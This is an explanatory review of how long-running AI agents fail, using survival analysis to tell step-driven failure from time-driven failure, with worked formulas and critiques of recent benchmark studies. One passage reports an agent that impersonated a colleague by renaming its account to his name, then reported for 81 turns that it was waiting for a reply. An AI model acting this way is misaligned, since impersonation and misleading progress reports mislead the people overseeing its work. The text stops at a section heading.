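# Separating step-driven and time-driven failure in long-running AI agents

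## Steps, clocks and the hazard of failure

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a command line or a web browser, that works through a task in a loop. In each pass through the loop, called a step, it reads its context (the instructions and a record of what has happened so far), takes an action and receives the result. Agents succeed less often on long tasks than on short ones, but long tasks involve both more steps and more elapsed time, so the lower success rate does not show which of the two causes the failures. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics used to study how long patients live and machines last, offers ways to try to separate them.

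Suppose an agent repairing a code base needs 60 steps to find the bug, change a few files and get the tests to pass. Each step takes about a minute, most of it spent waiting for the tests, and adds 1,500 tokens to the context (a token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which language models read and write). If the agent makes a fatal mistake at step 50, it also makes it at about minute 50, with 75,000 tokens in the context. Nobody can tell from the log of this run whether the number of steps, the elapsed time or the length of the context mattered. A thousand more runs at the same pace would not help, because all three would still increase together.

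### Four clocks

Steps and context tokens usually rise together, but not always. An agent that replaces its history with a summary can take its hundredth step with a short context, while a single step that prints a large log file may add as many tokens as thirty ordinary steps. Elapsed time is wall-clock time since the run began, including waiting, so a run that waits twelve hours overnight for a person's approval gains elapsed time but no steps. Pace, the number of steps per unit of elapsed time, depends on the hardware and tools as well as the agent.

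Human time, the fourth measure, is how long a skilled person needs for the task. It is a property of the task, so it does not advance during the agent's run. The best-known measurements of agents on long tasks use human time. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, plots an agent's success rate against human time and fits a curve. The agent's time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives it a stated chance of success, usually 50%. METR's measurements page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty, not of the time an agent spends, so an agent with a two-hour horizon does not necessarily work for two hours.

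To measure how long tasks take humans, METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt them as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so attempts of one and four hours give two hours. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced the method in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, with 170 tasks and more than 800 human attempts totaling 2,529 hours. For 21 tasks, they used researchers' estimates instead. Human times also depend a good deal on who does the task. On a small set of METR's own coding issues, Kwa and colleagues found that outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code.

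This plot shows neither the agent's step count nor its running time. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. It does not report exact running times because they vary so much with the company serving the model and with the agent's setup. Running times can differ widely even on one benchmark. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that, in simulations of running time on OSWorld 2.0, a set of computer-use tasks, that model scored 72.6% at roughly 40 minutes per task, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at roughly 75 minutes. The human time of the tasks was the same for both. The comparison does not show that less time means fewer failures, because the models differ and a shorter run can come from fewer steps or from quicker ones.

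The time a task takes a human is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks, allowing the relation between human time and difficulty to be curved. The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

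Horizons have grown quickly. METR puts GPT-5, which it added in August 2025, at about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives about 5 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and about 12 for Claude Opus 4.6, the latter with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it then had. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements on November 20 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report that takes its figure from The Information, writes that models such as GPT-6 Astra now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

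Faisal adds that most human times in the new suite are estimates. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated how much uncertainty in human times affects the existing horizons. Accounting for failed human attempts raised them by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time barely changed, so the trend is more reliable than any single horizon. The human-time axis is least reliable for the longest tasks, which are also the most likely to run long enough for elapsed time to contribute to failure.

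### Adding steps, adding time

Failure is step-driven if adding steps while holding elapsed time fixed raises the hazard, which is the rate of failing among runs that have not yet failed. It is time-driven if adding elapsed time while holding steps fixed raises the hazard. An agent can have both kinds of failure.

Suppose an agent repairs code for an hour and takes 60 steps. To add steps without adding time, an experimenter could serve the model on faster hardware and give it a longer job of the same kind, so that it takes 120 steps within the hour. To add time without adding steps, the experimenter could freeze the agent for an hour after step 30 and then let it continue. Everything else has to carry on during the freeze, so colleagues keep changing the code and the agent's login may expire. If the agent has a 1% chance of failing at every step and elapsed time has no effect, it survives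 the original 60 steps with probability 0.99^60, or about 55%. If the 1% chance applies to every minute instead and the number of steps has no effect, its chance of surviving the original hour is also about 55%.

| Run | Steps | Elapsed time | Success if only steps matter | Success if only time matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original repair | 60 | 1 hour | 55% | 55% |
| More steps in the same hour | 120 | 1 hour | 30% | 55% |
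| Same steps with an hour's freeze | 60 | 2 hours | 55% | 30% |
| Longer task at the usual pace | 120 | 2 hours | 30% | 30% |

The two accounts make the same prediction for the bottom row, which describes what ordinarily happens when a task gets longer. Their predictions differ only in the middle rows, which require deliberately designed experiments. Adding steps normally adds context tokens too, so step-driven failure, as defined here, includes any harm from a longer context. Separating out that harm requires a further change, such as lengthening the prompt while keeping the number of steps the same.

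The right fix for an unreliable agent depends on whether steps or elapsed time cause its failures. If steps are the cause, shortening the plan from 60 steps to 30 raises success from 55% to 74%, even if the work still takes the full hour. A check after each step can also catch an error before later steps build on it. Neither does much about a login that expires after 50 minutes, and checks may make that problem worse because they take time. Time-driven failure can be reduced by refreshing whatever has gone out of date, which for the code repair means fetching the current version of the code and renewing the login before going on. Restarting the agent helps too, but it is poor evidence about the cause, because a restart that clears the context resets steps, tokens and elapsed time together.

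### Survival, hazard and censoring

Pick a clock, and let $T$ be the point on it at which a run fails. The survival function is the probability that the run has not yet failed at point $t$,

$$S(t) = \Pr(T > t),$$

and the hazard is the rate of failing at $t$ among the runs that have got that far:

$$h(t) = \lim_{\Delta \to 0} \frac{\Pr(t \le T < t + \Delta \mid T \ge t)}{\Delta}.$$

Adding up the hazard from the start gives the cumulative hazard $H(t) = \int_0^t h(u)\,du$, which equals $-\log S(t)$. When the cumulative hazard reaches 0.69, a run has an even chance of not having failed, and a further 0.69 halves that chance.

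Steps come in whole numbers, so on that clock the hazard is a plain probability, $h_j = \Pr(T = j \mid T \ge j)$, and survival through $n$ steps is a product:

$$S(n) = \prod_{j=1}^{n} (1 - h_j).$$

If $h_j = 0.01$ at every step, $S(60)$ is 0.547 and $H(60)$ is 0.603. The hazard can also vary between steps. An agent that fails at 2% per step for its first ten steps, while it explores the code, and at 0.5% per step for the remaining fifty would survive all sixty steps 64% of the time.

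A hazard always has a unit, whether per step, per minute of elapsed time or per minute of human time. The hazard per elapsed minute is roughly the hazard per step times the number of steps per minute. At one step a minute the two numbers are the same, which is why the original repair could not separate them.

Survival analysis treats failure as final, which suits agents less well than patients. An agent may break a file at step 12 and fix it at step 20. The point of failure is therefore the first error from which the run never recovers, and it is often clear only after reviewing the whole run.

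Some runs are censored, meaning that they end before any failure is observed. The agent reaches its token or time limit, or finishes the task correctly at step 45, and the analyst knows only that it had not failed by then. The Kaplan–Meier method handles censoring by calculating the survival rate at each failure from only the runs still under observation, then multiplying these rates together. Suppose 100 runs start and 4 fail at step 10, so 96% survive. At step 15, another 16 run out of tokens. At step 20, 4 of the remaining 80 fail, so 95% of those survive. The estimated probability of surviving past step 20 is 0.96 × 0.95, or about 91%. Counting the 16 censored runs as failures would have given 76%. The method assumes that the runs cut off at step 15 were no more likely to fail than the others. This is doubtful for agents, because an agent stuck repeating the same steps uses up its tokens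 quickly and was probably about to fail.

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) applies these tools to agents over at most 20 steps. The event is the first step at which an agent makes a claim that ends the episode, and a run that reaches step 20 without one counts as censored. The hazard model is a logistic regression,

$$\log\frac{h_i(t)}{1 - h_i(t)} = \alpha_t + X_i^{\top}\beta,$$

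where $\alpha_t$ gives every step its own baseline and $X_i$ records the experimental conditions of agent $i$. A claim that ends the run is not the same as a mistake, but the same bookkeeping would serve for mistakes. The clock in this model is the step, and elapsed time does not enter.

### Three curves

Analysts mostly describe survival with one of three formulas. We can compare the formulas by setting survival to 50% at 60 minutes in each ($T_{50} = 60$) and calculating survival at 120 minutes.

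The exponential curve has a constant hazard $\lambda$:

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t} = 2^{-t/T_{50}}.$$

Here $\lambda$ is about 0.0116 per minute, and survival at 120 minutes is 25%. Ord (2025), in *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?*, proposed this curve for METR's data, with $T_{50}$ as the agent's half-life. Ord points out that this half-life is measured in the minutes a human would need for the task, not in clock time. A good fit therefore wouldn't show whether steps or hours cause the failures. The curve also fixes the other horizons, so the 80% horizon must be 0.322 times the 50% horizon, or 19 minutes in the example.

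A Weibull curve adds a shape $k$ and a scale $s$:

$$S(t) = \exp\{-(t/s)^k\}, \qquad h(t) = \frac{k}{s}\left(\frac{t}{s}\right)^{k-1}.$$

The hazard falls during the run if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. At $k = 1$ the curve is the exponential again. Survival at 120 minutes is 38% with $k = 0.5$ and 6% with $k = 2$. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) reports that fits to agent benchmarks have tended to give $k$ below 1.

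METR's own curve is the log-logistic. Kwa and colleagues model success as a logistic function of the logarithm of human time, and rearranging their formula gives

$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/T_{50})^{\beta}}.$$

For $\beta = 1$, survival at 120 minutes is one third. The hazard falls throughout if $\beta$ is at most 1, but rises and then falls if $\beta$ is greater than 1. The 80% horizon is $4^{-1/\beta}$ times the 50% horizon, which is a quarter of the 50% horizon when $\beta = 1$.

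It is hard to tell from measured horizons which of these curves fits better. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. Their ratio is about 0.25, which matches the log-logistic with $\beta = 1$. Ord judged this close enough to the exponential's 0.322, given the noise, to keep the exponential. On 15-minute tasks, the example curves differ by only four points, with success rates of 84% for the exponential and 80% for the log-logistic. At four hours the rates are 6% and 20%, but the benchmarks include far fewer tasks of that length, and the human times for those tasks are more often estimates.

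A more basic problem with using such a curve to describe what happens during a run is that most agent benchmarks record only whether the agent had succeeded by the end. Kwa and colleagues convert every score to success or failure, using a threshold based on human performance where the original score was continuous. A failed run on a four-hour task might have gone wrong at step 3 or at step 300, and the recorded result would be the same. Each task also has only one length, so the points at 15 minutes and at four hours come from different tasks, which may differ in hidden difficulty as well as in length. METR reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

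Reading the horizon curve as survival within one task therefore requires what Zhao calls the prefix assumption, that the first part of a long task is as hard as that same part given as a whole task. Zhao proves that if end-of-task scores are compatible with this assumption, no analysis of those scores can show that it is false. Checkpoints avoid this limit. At each checkpoint, a point fixed in advance, someone scores the run as still correct or already wrong. A run that is right at step 20 and wrong at step 40 failed somewhere in between. If the log also has time stamps, the failure can be located in elapsed time too, though step count and elapsed time will still move together unless the pace varies from run to run.

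## How failures build up with the number of steps

The simplest model of step-driven failure gives every step the same chance $p$ of going right, whatever happened before it, and makes any error fatal. The chance of getting through $N$ steps is then

$$S(N) = p^N.$$

At $p = 0.99$ this falls below one half at 69 steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula around to get the number of steps a model can complete with probability $s$:

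$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}.$$

With $p$ at 99.5%, the chance of success falls below one half at 139 steps, and with $p$ at 99.9%, it does so at 693. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of steps a model can take before this happens. An improvement from 99% to 99.5% therefore looks like almost no progress on a test of single steps, even though the model can finish tasks about twice as long.

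The formula $p^N$ assumes a constant hazard of $1-p$ per step. Real agents depart from this in several ways, some raising the hazard and others lowering it.

### Errors that breed errors

Sinha and colleagues designed a task so easy that only its length should cause errors. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. The task requires no planning or outside knowledge. Most of the seven Qwen3 and Gemma3 models tested were nearly perfect on the first turn. Within 15 turns, however, even the best model, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of having made no errors. Under the $p^N$ law, that implies a success rate of at most 95.5% per turn, well below the near-perfect accuracy seen on the first turn.

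The scoring counts a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake does not automatically make later turns count as wrong. Accuracy per turn still fell over time, either because the context was growing or because the models were reacting to their own mistakes in it.

Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' past answers to contain a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so context length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors rose. They call this self-conditioning: a model becomes more likely to make mistakes when its context contains its earlier ones. The two effects respond differently to model size. Very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 were almost perfect at turn 100 with a clean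 history, but errors in the history still lowered their accuracy.

By contrast, when Qwen3 models had reasoning switched on, so that they wrote out their working before answering, their accuracy stayed level at turn 100 even if every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this may be because reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right over continuing the pattern in the context, and because the context doesn't include the working from earlier turns. They found no references to earlier answers in the working. Reasoning models could also complete more steps in a single reply. With a success rate of at least 80%, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while non-reasoning models that answered directly failed beyond six. These are 2025 models, and self-conditioning may be weaker in the reasoning models that now run most agents.

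Self-conditioning begins only after a mistake, so it cannot make the first mistake happen sooner. In a running total, the first uncorrected mistake already makes the answer wrong, so self-conditioning starts too late to affect whether the task fails. It raises the hazard of failure only where early errors don't cause failure by themselves, as when an agent types a few clumsy commands that do no lasting damage but make a fatal command more likely.

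Agents make many errors that they can recover from. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites the example of SWE-agent, a program that lets a model edit code. With GPT-4, 90.5% of its edits eventually succeeded, but only 57.2% did after a failed edit. Hard files probably account for some of that gap, because the failed edits weren't randomly assigned. Sinha and colleagues provide better evidence because they chose where to put the errors in their rewritten histories.

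### Steps that get harder

The hazard of a first error can also rise by itself. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, study puzzles in which a model must track an exact state through a sequence of operations. They propose that the error rate grows with depth $d$,

$$\epsilon(d) = \epsilon_0 + \gamma\,\frac{d}{L_{\text{eff}}},$$

where $\epsilon_0$ is the starting rate, $\gamma$ sets how fast the rate grows, and $L_{\text{eff}}$ is the number of steps over which the model keeps a usable grip on what it has written. Their estimate of the growth is about 0.001 per step. Adding up the rates gives a bound on the chance of $m$ correct steps,

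$$\exp\left(-m\epsilon_0 - \frac{\gamma\, m(m+1)}{2L_{\text{eff}}}\right),$$

and the $m^2$ term makes success fall faster than $p^N$. GPT-4o solved 78% of puzzles at depth 10 and 34% at depth 30, where $p^N$ would give $0.78^3$, or 47%. However, Guo and colleagues fitted their rates to this same curve of accuracy against depth. They did not measure the error rate at each step of a correct run, so the fit does not show that it rises during a run.

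*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (Hou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern more widely. The researchers had five models repeat an operation many times in one reply, without tools. The models shifted letters along the alphabet, added long numbers or multiplied strings of Pauli operators, which are matrices from quantum mechanics. The constant-rate law did not fit any of the 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high and then dropped around a characteristic length, which ranged from 7 to 344 positions. The Weibull form fit 14 of the 19 curves best, and a decline this steep means a shape $k$ above 1.

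Hou and colleagues conclude that errors at different positions depend on one another. The curves alone cannot show this, because independent errors with a rising rate would produce the same shape. Each length also used a separate set of problems, and a model might do worse on long problems from the first position. In a more informative experiment, they cut the Pauli problems into pieces, prompted Gemini 2.5 Pro with each piece separately and had it join the results. The length at which it got half the problems right rose from about 80 to 136 with two pieces and 155 with three. If the error rate were constant and independent, the split would have made no difference, since the number of multiplications stayed the same. The length of each unbroken stretch of work therefore matters, as well as the total amount.

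The cause could be the attention mechanism, the part of a model that picks out relevant earlier text. Raju and Netrapalli (2026) argue in *A Model of Errors in Transformers* that small errors there add up harmlessly until their total crosses a threshold and the model outputs something wrong. A two-parameter formula based on this idea matched the results of most of their tests on Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1.

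These curves all compare separate tasks of different lengths. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) instead scored every step of the same runs. In each of 20 runs, Qwen3-8B, with reasoning off, processed 400 records one at a time. For each record, it had to write a running count, copy a code, add two numbers and flag the code if it had already seen it. The hazard of a first mistake about duplicates rose from 0.0019 per step before step 200 to 0.011 after it. The running count had no errors in 8,000 steps.

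Part of the rise comes from the experiment's design. Some codes reappeared after gaps of 150 or 300 steps, which can only happen late in a run, and the model missed many of those. Misses did not increase for codes that came back after 5 or 40 steps. False alarms on new codes rose from 1 in 3,860 before step 200 to 39 in 3,740 after it. Self-conditioning does not seem to be necessary for the rise. When Serval counted only steps with no earlier error of any kind, the hazard still rose from 3 errors in 2,682 steps to 5 in 385, although this comparison is based on only eight errors.

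Serval notes that the design cannot separate the effects of time, context length and the number of codes to remember. In a later experiment, the computer accidentally went to sleep during two runs, which added time but no steps. Serval discarded and repeated both runs, following a rule fixed in advance.

### Steps or context length?

Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, tried to separate the effects of step count and context length. The study covers nine models, four kinds of task and 10,664 runs. In three of the task types, the model works through a sequence of instructions to track account balances, follow a variable through reassignments or edit a string. Mittal presented the same task instances, each with 2 to 32 operations, in three ways. In the natural regime, each operation arrives in its own turn and the full history stays in the context. The compressed regime keeps the separate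 turns but shortens the history and passes the current state along. The padded regime delivers all the operations in a single turn.

Mittal measured the decline as the change in the log-odds of success each time the number of operations doubles. The last column converts this into odds over the full range.

| Regime | Turns | History | Slope per doubling | Odds of success at 32 operations, relative to 2 |
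|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | One per operation | Full | −0.44 | 17% |
| Compressed | One per operation | Shortened | −0.69 | 6% |
| Padded | One in total | None needed | −0.40 | 20% |

Shortening the context made the decline steeper, which is hard to explain if long contexts are the main cause. Mittal concludes that the number of steps causes the decline. But compressing the context also removed the model's record of its earlier work, and that loss may have hurt performance and hidden some benefit of the shorter context.

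In the padded regime, the model takes a single step however many operations the task contains, and success still declines at about the natural rate. So the decline follows the number of dependent operations, whether the agent works through them in 32 steps or in one. Mittal did not vary or report elapsed time, and 32 turns normally take longer than two. The experiment therefore separates operations from context length but not from time, except perhaps in the padded regime, where time probably grew less with the number of operations.

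Several of the study's other figures are inconsistent. Mittal reports an average per-step reliability of 0.61 and uses the $p^N$ law to project success of 0.42 on tasks of 8 steps and 0.24 on tasks of 100. But $0.61^8$ is about 0.02, and no single rate fits both projections, since success of 0.42 at 8 steps requires a per-step reliability of 0.90 and 0.24 at 100 steps requires 0.986. Averaging many different curves, some of them almost flat, could produce such numbers, but then the average reliability of 0.61 is of little use for predicting success on long tasks.

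Mittal also writes that the hazard rises within runs, because accuracy per step fell from 0.58 in the first third of long runs to 0.44 in the last third. These figures include steps taken after an error, but a hazard of first failure should count only runs that have not yet failed. Mittal finds that agents rarely recover from an error, so accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant. For example, if 3% of the remaining correct runs went wrong at each step and stayed wrong, accuracy would average 85% over the first ten steps and 46% over steps 21 to 30.

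The fourth task is closer to real agent work because the model has to follow a hidden chain by calling a tool at each link, so it cannot plan the route in advance. Mittal says that eight of the nine models were at or near ceiling with two links, but the study's results show seven, with Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite succeeding 20% of the time and Llama-3.2-1B never. The other seven collapsed as the chain grew, and on this task success seems to fall faster than the geometric law predicts. DeepSeek-V3 went from 100% at four links to 67% at eight and 27% at sixteen, where $p^N$ would predict 45% from the result at eight. Qwen2.5-72B went from 87% at eight to 13% at sixteen, against a prediction of 76%. All the scores are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably rests on only 15 attempts, but a drop from 87% to 13% is too large to be noise.

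These are mostly older models, but newer ones decline too. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests how well models write code for 3D worlds in which one event sets off the next. GPT-6 Astra's score on chains of 13 stages was about a fifth of its score on short chains. The same model running inside OpenAI's Codex command-line tool had the smallest drop of the systems compared. The stages are events in the simulated world, so scores again fell as the amount of connected work grew. The number of agent steps may have grown more slowly than the number of stages, or not at all.

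### Do correlated errors speed up the decline?

*Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, with 23,392 runs in total. It sorted the tasks into four groups by how long they take a human. With a standard agent loop, mean success was 76.3% on tasks of up to 5 minutes, 59.8% on tasks of 5 to 30 minutes, 50.5% on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours, and 52.1% on longer tasks. A survival curve can never rise, so the increase from 50.5% to 52.1% shows that the groups, which contain different tasks, are not points on one curve.

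Khanal and colleagues nevertheless compare the groups with $p^N$ and report that success falls faster than the formula predicts. They treat the 5-to-30-minute tasks as twice as long as the shortest ones and the next group as four times as long. Qwen3 30B had a 75.8% success rate on the shortest tasks, so the formula predicts $0.758^4$, or 33%, for the group four times as long, but the actual rate was 22.2%. They attribute the faster fall to positively correlated errors, because a confused agent tends to stay confused.

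Positive correlation of this kind has the opposite effect. Suppose each step succeeds 90% of the time on average. If steps are independent, ten in a row succeed with probability $0.9^{10}$, or 35%. Now let neighboring steps have a correlation $\rho$ of 0.5, with the average still at 90%. After a success the next step succeeds with probability $p + \rho(1-p)$, or 95%, and after a failure with probability 45%. The chance that all ten succeed is

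$$p\,[\,p + \rho(1-p)\,]^{N-1} = 0.9 \times 0.95^{9} \approx 0.57.$$

When failures are correlated, they cluster in fewer runs, so more runs have none. Khanal and colleagues reach the opposite result in their appendix because they give the correlation term the wrong sign. Self-conditioning can't explain their result either, because it begins only after a mistake and so doesn't change the chance of an error-free run. A share of error-free runs below the geometric prediction needs another cause, such as a hazard that rises even when no mistake has been made.

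It also isn't clear that there is a shortfall to explain. With the same fourfold multiplier, eight of the ten models beat the $p^N$ prediction on tasks of 30 minutes to two hours. DeepSeek V3 scored 84.8% against a prediction of 74%, and Mistral 24B scored 62.6% against 30%. Only Qwen3 30B and GLM-4.5 Air fell below it. On the 5-to-30-minute tasks, with the twofold multiplier, four models fell clearly below the prediction. Both multipliers are guesses about how many more steps a longer task takes.

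The experimental setup caused some failures itself by stopping runs that reached a fixed number of steps, used 120,000 input tokens, or repeated the same tool call three times within six steps. Long tasks are more likely to hit the first two limits. A pass rate counts the stopped runs as failures, whereas survival analysis would treat many of them as censored.

Khanal and colleagues also found that the share of GLM-4.5 Air's runs that ended before it completed the first subtask rose from 1% on the shortest tasks to 25% on the longest. They interpret this as a sign of correlated errors. A simpler explanation is that long tasks are harder from the start, which would violate the prefix assumption. They also compared document processing with software engineering. Document-processing tasks that take people 45 to 60 minutes can need only 4 to 8 tool calls, while software tasks that take people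 the same time need 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average share of subtasks completed fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software engineering, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document processing. This would be expected if steps matter more than human time, though the two domains differ in other ways too. Khanal and colleagues did not compare results by elapsed time, although the run logs have time stamps.

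### Recovery and the long-run hazard

Agents often repair their errors, which the $p^N$ law assumes they can't do. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) classifies successful runs on 36 command-line tasks. In 39 to 44% of these runs, depending on how the agent had been trained, the agent noticed and fixed an error.

Wang and colleagues describe recovery with a model of three states. A run is clean, contaminated (it contains an error that the agent may still undo) or failed for good. At each step a clean run becomes contaminated with probability $q$. A contaminated run returns to clean with probability $r$, fails with probability $b$, or stays as it is. If $c_n$ and $x_n$ are the probabilities that a run is clean or contaminated after $n$ steps, then

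$$c_{n+1} = (1-q)\,c_n + r\,x_n, \qquad x_{n+1} = q\,c_n + (1-r-b)\,x_n.$$

Failure happens only from the contaminated state, so the hazard at any step is $b$ times the share of contaminated runs among those that have not failed. That share starts at zero and climbs to a steady level. The hazard settles at one minus the larger eigenvalue of the two-by-two matrix of coefficients in these equations, which works out to

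$$h_\infty = \frac{(q+r+b) - \sqrt{(q+r+b)^2 - 4qb}}{2}.$$

When recovery is fast, this is close to $qb/(q+r+b)$. Wang and colleagues illustrate the model with $q = 0.03$ and $b = 0.05$, which they chose rather than estimated from data. The table shows the results for four recovery rates.

| Recovery rate $r$ | Long-run hazard per step | Not failed after 100 steps | Clean after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
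| 0 | 3.0% | 11% | 5% |
| 0.05 | 1.3% | 31% | 23% |
| 0.10 | 0.9% | 44% | 36% |
| 0.25 | 0.5% | 64% | 58% |

Without recovery, the chance of being clean after 100 steps is $0.97^{100}$, so the $p^N$ law is the special case $r = 0$. In the long run, 60% of the surviving runs in this case are contaminated, and half of the survivors fail within about 23 further steps. At $r = 0.25$, only 9% of the survivors are contaminated, and half fail within about 150 further steps. From there, doubling the recovery rate lowers the hazard from 0.46% to 0.26% per step, about as much as halving the error rate, which lowers it to 0.24%.

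The hazard in the model also rises even though all the rates stay constant. With no recovery, the hazard is zero at the first step, 1.1% after 10 steps and 2.5% after 50, and it approaches 3%. With $r = 0.25$, it levels off within about ten steps. A hazard that rises over the first 50 steps therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the agent is making errors more often, because contaminated runs may be accumulating.

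Recovery depends heavily on whether something signals the error. Most agents in *ASIWorld* (2026), a simulated survival game, eventually got past explicit errors, often after a lot of trial and error. They did worse on details that no error message prompted them to check. Serval tested this directly by adding 10 to the running count in the model's own history. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number and never corrected it. When a message with the true count came before each later record, all 20 runs were correct again within two steps. In the three-state model, $r$ was zero without the message and close to one with it.

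A single reminder was less reliable in another of Serval's experiments, where irrelevant text before every record kept disrupting the count and the reminder came after the first error. Eight of the 15 affected runs returned to the correct count for at least five steps, but four of those eight later lost it again.

### Early errors that surface late

Contamination also creates a gap between the step that causes a failure and the step where the failure becomes visible. Wang and colleagues used Claude to annotate 95 failed runs of multi-agent systems. In the larger of their two collections, the error behind the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the median gap between that error and the visible symptom was 67% of the run. In 72% of the failed runs, the log contained evidence against the error before the failure, but agents acted on it in only 7 runs. Sometimes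 an agent or a check flagged a problem, but no response removed the error completely. The response typically changed the next action but left the underlying false belief in place.

The recovery rate cannot be estimated from these runs because they all failed, so the sample excludes any run in which the agents fully repaired their mistakes and succeeded. The only human check on the annotations was a comparison with existing labels for the decisive mistake. Claude's choice was within one step of the human one in 59% of the runs.

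*LongDS-Bench* (2026) finds a similar pattern in long data-analysis sessions. Its largest category of long-horizon error is the cascade, in which a turn is correct in itself but builds on a wrong result from an earlier turn. An analyst who marks the first wrong output as the point of failure would attribute the failure to a step that was carried out correctly.

The early origins could reflect a hazard that falls as the run goes on, but they could also arise because failing agents often repeat steps, which lengthens the run and makes the origin look earlier as a share of it. If the hazard were constant and all runs had the same length, the median origin would come as early as 18% of the way through only if about 98% of runs failed. The same runs can also give opposite hazard shapes, with most failures early when dated by origin and late when dated by symptom.

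The delay between a mistake and its symptom matters even more when separating step-driven from time-driven failure. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that has to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. It renames its chat account "Alex Turner", sends the question to somebody else and then reports for 81 turns that it is waiting for a reply. The run ends after 22 minutes with nothing done. The mistakes that caused the failure came before the waiting began, so a faster clock or a shorter wait would not have prevented them. Dating the failure by its symptom, the long wait, would wrongly count it as evidence for time-driven failure.

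## How elapsed time can cause failure

Elapsed time can cause an agent to fail only by changing something outside the language model, such as the files it edits or the server it runs on, or by changing what goes into the model's context. The model's weights stay fixed while the agent runs, and each reply depends only on the text in the context, apart from some randomness in how the model picks words. If an experimenter freezes an agent for an hour after step 30 and then sends the model exactly the same context, every possible reply is as likely as it was before the freeze.

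Without a timestamp in the text or another input that carries the elapsed time, a model cannot distinguish a pause of ten seconds from one of ten days. *ChronoState* (2026) proposes supplying the elapsed time to a frozen model through a hidden input, which the model can use to determine whether old information is still good.

### Stale information and timestamps

The most familiar channel is a world that changes while the agent waits. An agent reads a file at minute 10, a colleague edits it at minute 40, and at minute 70 the agent saves its own version over the colleague's. If such edits arrive at a constant rate $\mu$ per hour, the chance that information read $a$ hours ago is out of date is

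$$1 - e^{-\mu a}.$$

If a file is edited once every eight hours on average, the chance that it has changed since the agent read it is 12% after one hour and 63% after eight. This chance depends on the time since the last read, which can be much shorter than the run. Rereading the file resets it, so an agent that rereads every hour never faces a risk above 12% when it saves, however long it has been running.

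*Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (Cheng, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models repeat a tool call when the earlier result may be out of date. Its dataset, TicToc, has 1,864 conversations, each ending with a question about something an earlier tool call covered. Each conversation has three versions, which differ only in how much time passes before the last question. The gaps are shorter for subjects that change quickly, such as share prices, than for slower ones, such as regulations. At least five people judged whether the agent should call a tool again or answer from what it had, and the researchers kept the 3,016 of 5,592 cases with a clear preference. A model's score is the average of its accuracy on cases where people preferred a new call and its accuracy on cases where they preferred a direct answer, so guessing gives 50%.

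This design holds steps fixed and varies only elapsed time, which ordinary agent runs almost never do. Without timestamps, the three versions are the same text, and the models scored close to 50%, as expected. With a timestamp on every message, no model scored above 65%.

In this experiment, Cheng and colleagues simulated waits by writing the gaps into the timestamps. That is a fair substitute for this channel, since a real wait would reach the model only through the same text. The outcome measure is weaker because it tested whether one decision matched people's preferences, and a mismatch need not make a task fail.

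Timestamps can also do harm when nothing else in the context has changed. A model might read a new date and repeat a search for the radius of the Earth. Such needless calls add steps, so a mistake about time can increase exposure to step-driven failure. Removing the timestamps would remove this effect, but it would also hide the age of information that has gone stale. Prompting improved most models' decisions only a little, but training them on such cases worked better.

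### Sessions that expire

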